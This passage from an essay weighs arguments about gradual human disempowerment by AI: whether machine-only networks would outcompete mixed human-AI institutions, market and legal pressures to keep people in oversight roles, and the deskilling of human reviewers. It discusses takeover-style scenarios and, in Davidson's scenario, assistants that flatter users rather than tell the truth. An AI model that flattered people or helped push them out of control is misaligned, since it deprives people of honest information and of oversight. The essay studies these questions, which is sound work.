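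The disagreement is largely about whether people can stop doing the work and still choose the goals. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which they often can't. A person unsure of her goals lets a powerful tool set them because that takes less effort. To choose them herself again, she would have to learn the plan the tool has been following, which may be far more than she could absorb. But shareholders can replace a chief executive without understanding every decision, as long as they can judge the results. The model therefore applies best where results are also hard to judge, as Critch imagines for his boards.

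Davidson thinks well-designed AI might govern better than people, who are often selfish and incompetent. But he also describes a way everyone could lose power. In that scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and most people come to prefer assistants that flatter them to ones that tell the truth. Those who insist on truthful AI control a shrinking share of the economy.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual disempowerment scenarios treat the public as passive and include feedback that speeds up the decline in human influence but none that slows it. English textile workers resisted automation by destroying machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička thinks workers threatened today may be better placed to organize, because many are highly skilled.

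Resistance makes a smooth, worldwide decline less likely, but it doesn't always succeed. The textile workers' revolt had little lasting effect on the use of machines. Jedlička also expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to organize to defend those companies.

### Does the market punish careless companies?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect market forces to help keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Their main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was the most careful of four large companies and became the most successful. Cruise took more risks and fell behind after regulators revoked its license, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after safety failures.

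Four companies are a small sample, and Cruise's penalty came from a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets often fail to reward safety. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies competed by cutting corners until regulation made them bear the costs. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism therefore depends on governments acting in time, which Critch doubts. They also exclude military AI, where the pressure to act faster than an opponent could be especially strong.

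They agree with Critch that a company can't have a person approve every action, because either the person will approve everything without looking or a less careful competitor will win. They instead expect people to audit the machines, monitor them and step in when something goes wrong. Agents could then complete most tasks as a machine-only network, while people decided which tasks the agents were allowed to do.

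### Would the next rise in intelligence include people?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in Science, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect people to remain part of the network. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organization: primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last, and writing and law let institutions coordinate for longer than any one person could. They conclude that the next leap will also be social and "deeply entangled with its forebears (us!)".

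This history is better evidence that intelligence will be social than that it will include people. Until recently, only people could hold a conversation, read a law or keep accounts, so every advanced society had to be made up of people. Evans and colleagues mention a Sumerian scribe who kept grain records without understanding the economy they served. The system depended on him because no machine could write, so his example can't show whether a system would keep a scribe once machines could do his job.

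Their comparison with evolution also allows for less attractive kinds of inclusion. They cite the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith, who described major transitions after which organisms that once reproduced independently could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes of their own, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands. People could likewise remain in a larger system but lose most of their independence, or they could be left outside it, as chimpanzees are outside human institutions.

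Evans and colleagues imagine eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents. With 400 billion agents, there would be 50 for each person, and a person could read only a tiny fraction of what those 50 agents wrote.

The essay's political argument for including people is stronger than its historical one. Evans and colleagues don't want any single concentration of intelligence to regulate itself, so they propose that AI systems in different parts of government and business check one another, with people in some of the roles. This is a good reason to design institutions that include people, but it doesn't show that they would outcompete institutions without people.

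Petter Holme, a network scientist, replied in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, that groups also produce stupidity, citing public debates about AI and the diminishing returns of academic research. He suggests that if collective intelligence and collective stupidity now cancel out, agents that learned from human knowledge may not get much beyond it, a possibility he thinks researchers should investigate first. He also warns against trusting analogies with human society, or predictions from people with a financial interest in AI. The essay he was replying to has three authors, all affiliated with Google.

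Agents sometimes make one another worse, as in Choi and colleagues' debates. But agents have also proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove, so they can go beyond existing human knowledge in at least one field. Holme's objection also applies to mixed groups, so it doesn't favor either side of the comparison.

### Laws and preferences that keep people involved

Someone injured by a machine needs a legal owner to sue, but no person has to take part in the machine's work. Tomašev and colleagues note that corporate law already holds a company responsible as a single entity, and they think similar rules could cover groups of agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities for AI agents, called A-corps. The paper considers the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, but argues that people could still vote, tax and regulate.

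Liability can still give a company a reason to keep a human reviewer who prevents expensive mistakes. But if insurers found that human reviewers caused more mistakes than they prevented, they would charge higher premiums to companies that kept them.

Professional licensing keeps people involved more directly. Where only a licensed professional may prescribe a drug, a patient needs that professional even if a machine has already chosen the right drug. Members of the profession have a financial reason to defend the rule, so it could last after the medical case for it has weakened. But a legislature can change the rule, and might do so if patients in another country did well without it.

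Some laws require human judgement for certain decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), regulators have made clear that a token review isn't enough. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Jedlička contrasts Europe's binding rules with the largely voluntary approach in the United States. The same company might therefore need a human reviewer in Europe but not in the United States.

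A law that requires a human reviewer can't ensure that she remains good at the job, so it could keep her in place after she has started to make the results worse. The World Economic Forum gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts and gradually loses the judgement she gained from writing them herself. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, and lack of practice reduces the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects from 40% to 20%. By the break-even formula, the share of the machine's right answers that she could overturn before lowering accuracy would fall from 4.4% to 2.2%.

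Some customers want a person for reasons other than accuracy. People still watch human chess players, although a phone can beat them. A patient may want to hear bad news from someone who can sympathize. In these cases the person is part of the service, so removing the person makes it worse even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. But these preferences can change. Jedlička expects some people to form close attachments to AI and others to resist it because they feel it threatens their freedom.

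### Whose aims count?

Whether a machine-only network outperforms a mixed one also depends on whose aims the measure includes. Suppose people and machines together produce 100 units of goods, 90 of which are things people want. Machines alone produce 150, but they use 100 to build more machines, leaving 50 for people. The machines outperform the mixed group on total output, but people receive 40 fewer units. In Critch's story, production keeps growing until no people are left to benefit from it.

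In the future Davidson considers more likely, all 150 units might go to people, but mostly to the few who own the machines. Those owners would prefer the machine-only economy to the mixed one, while people who had lost their wages and received little in return would not. Cotra's supremacy threshold measures output, so a sector could pass it even if most people were worse off.
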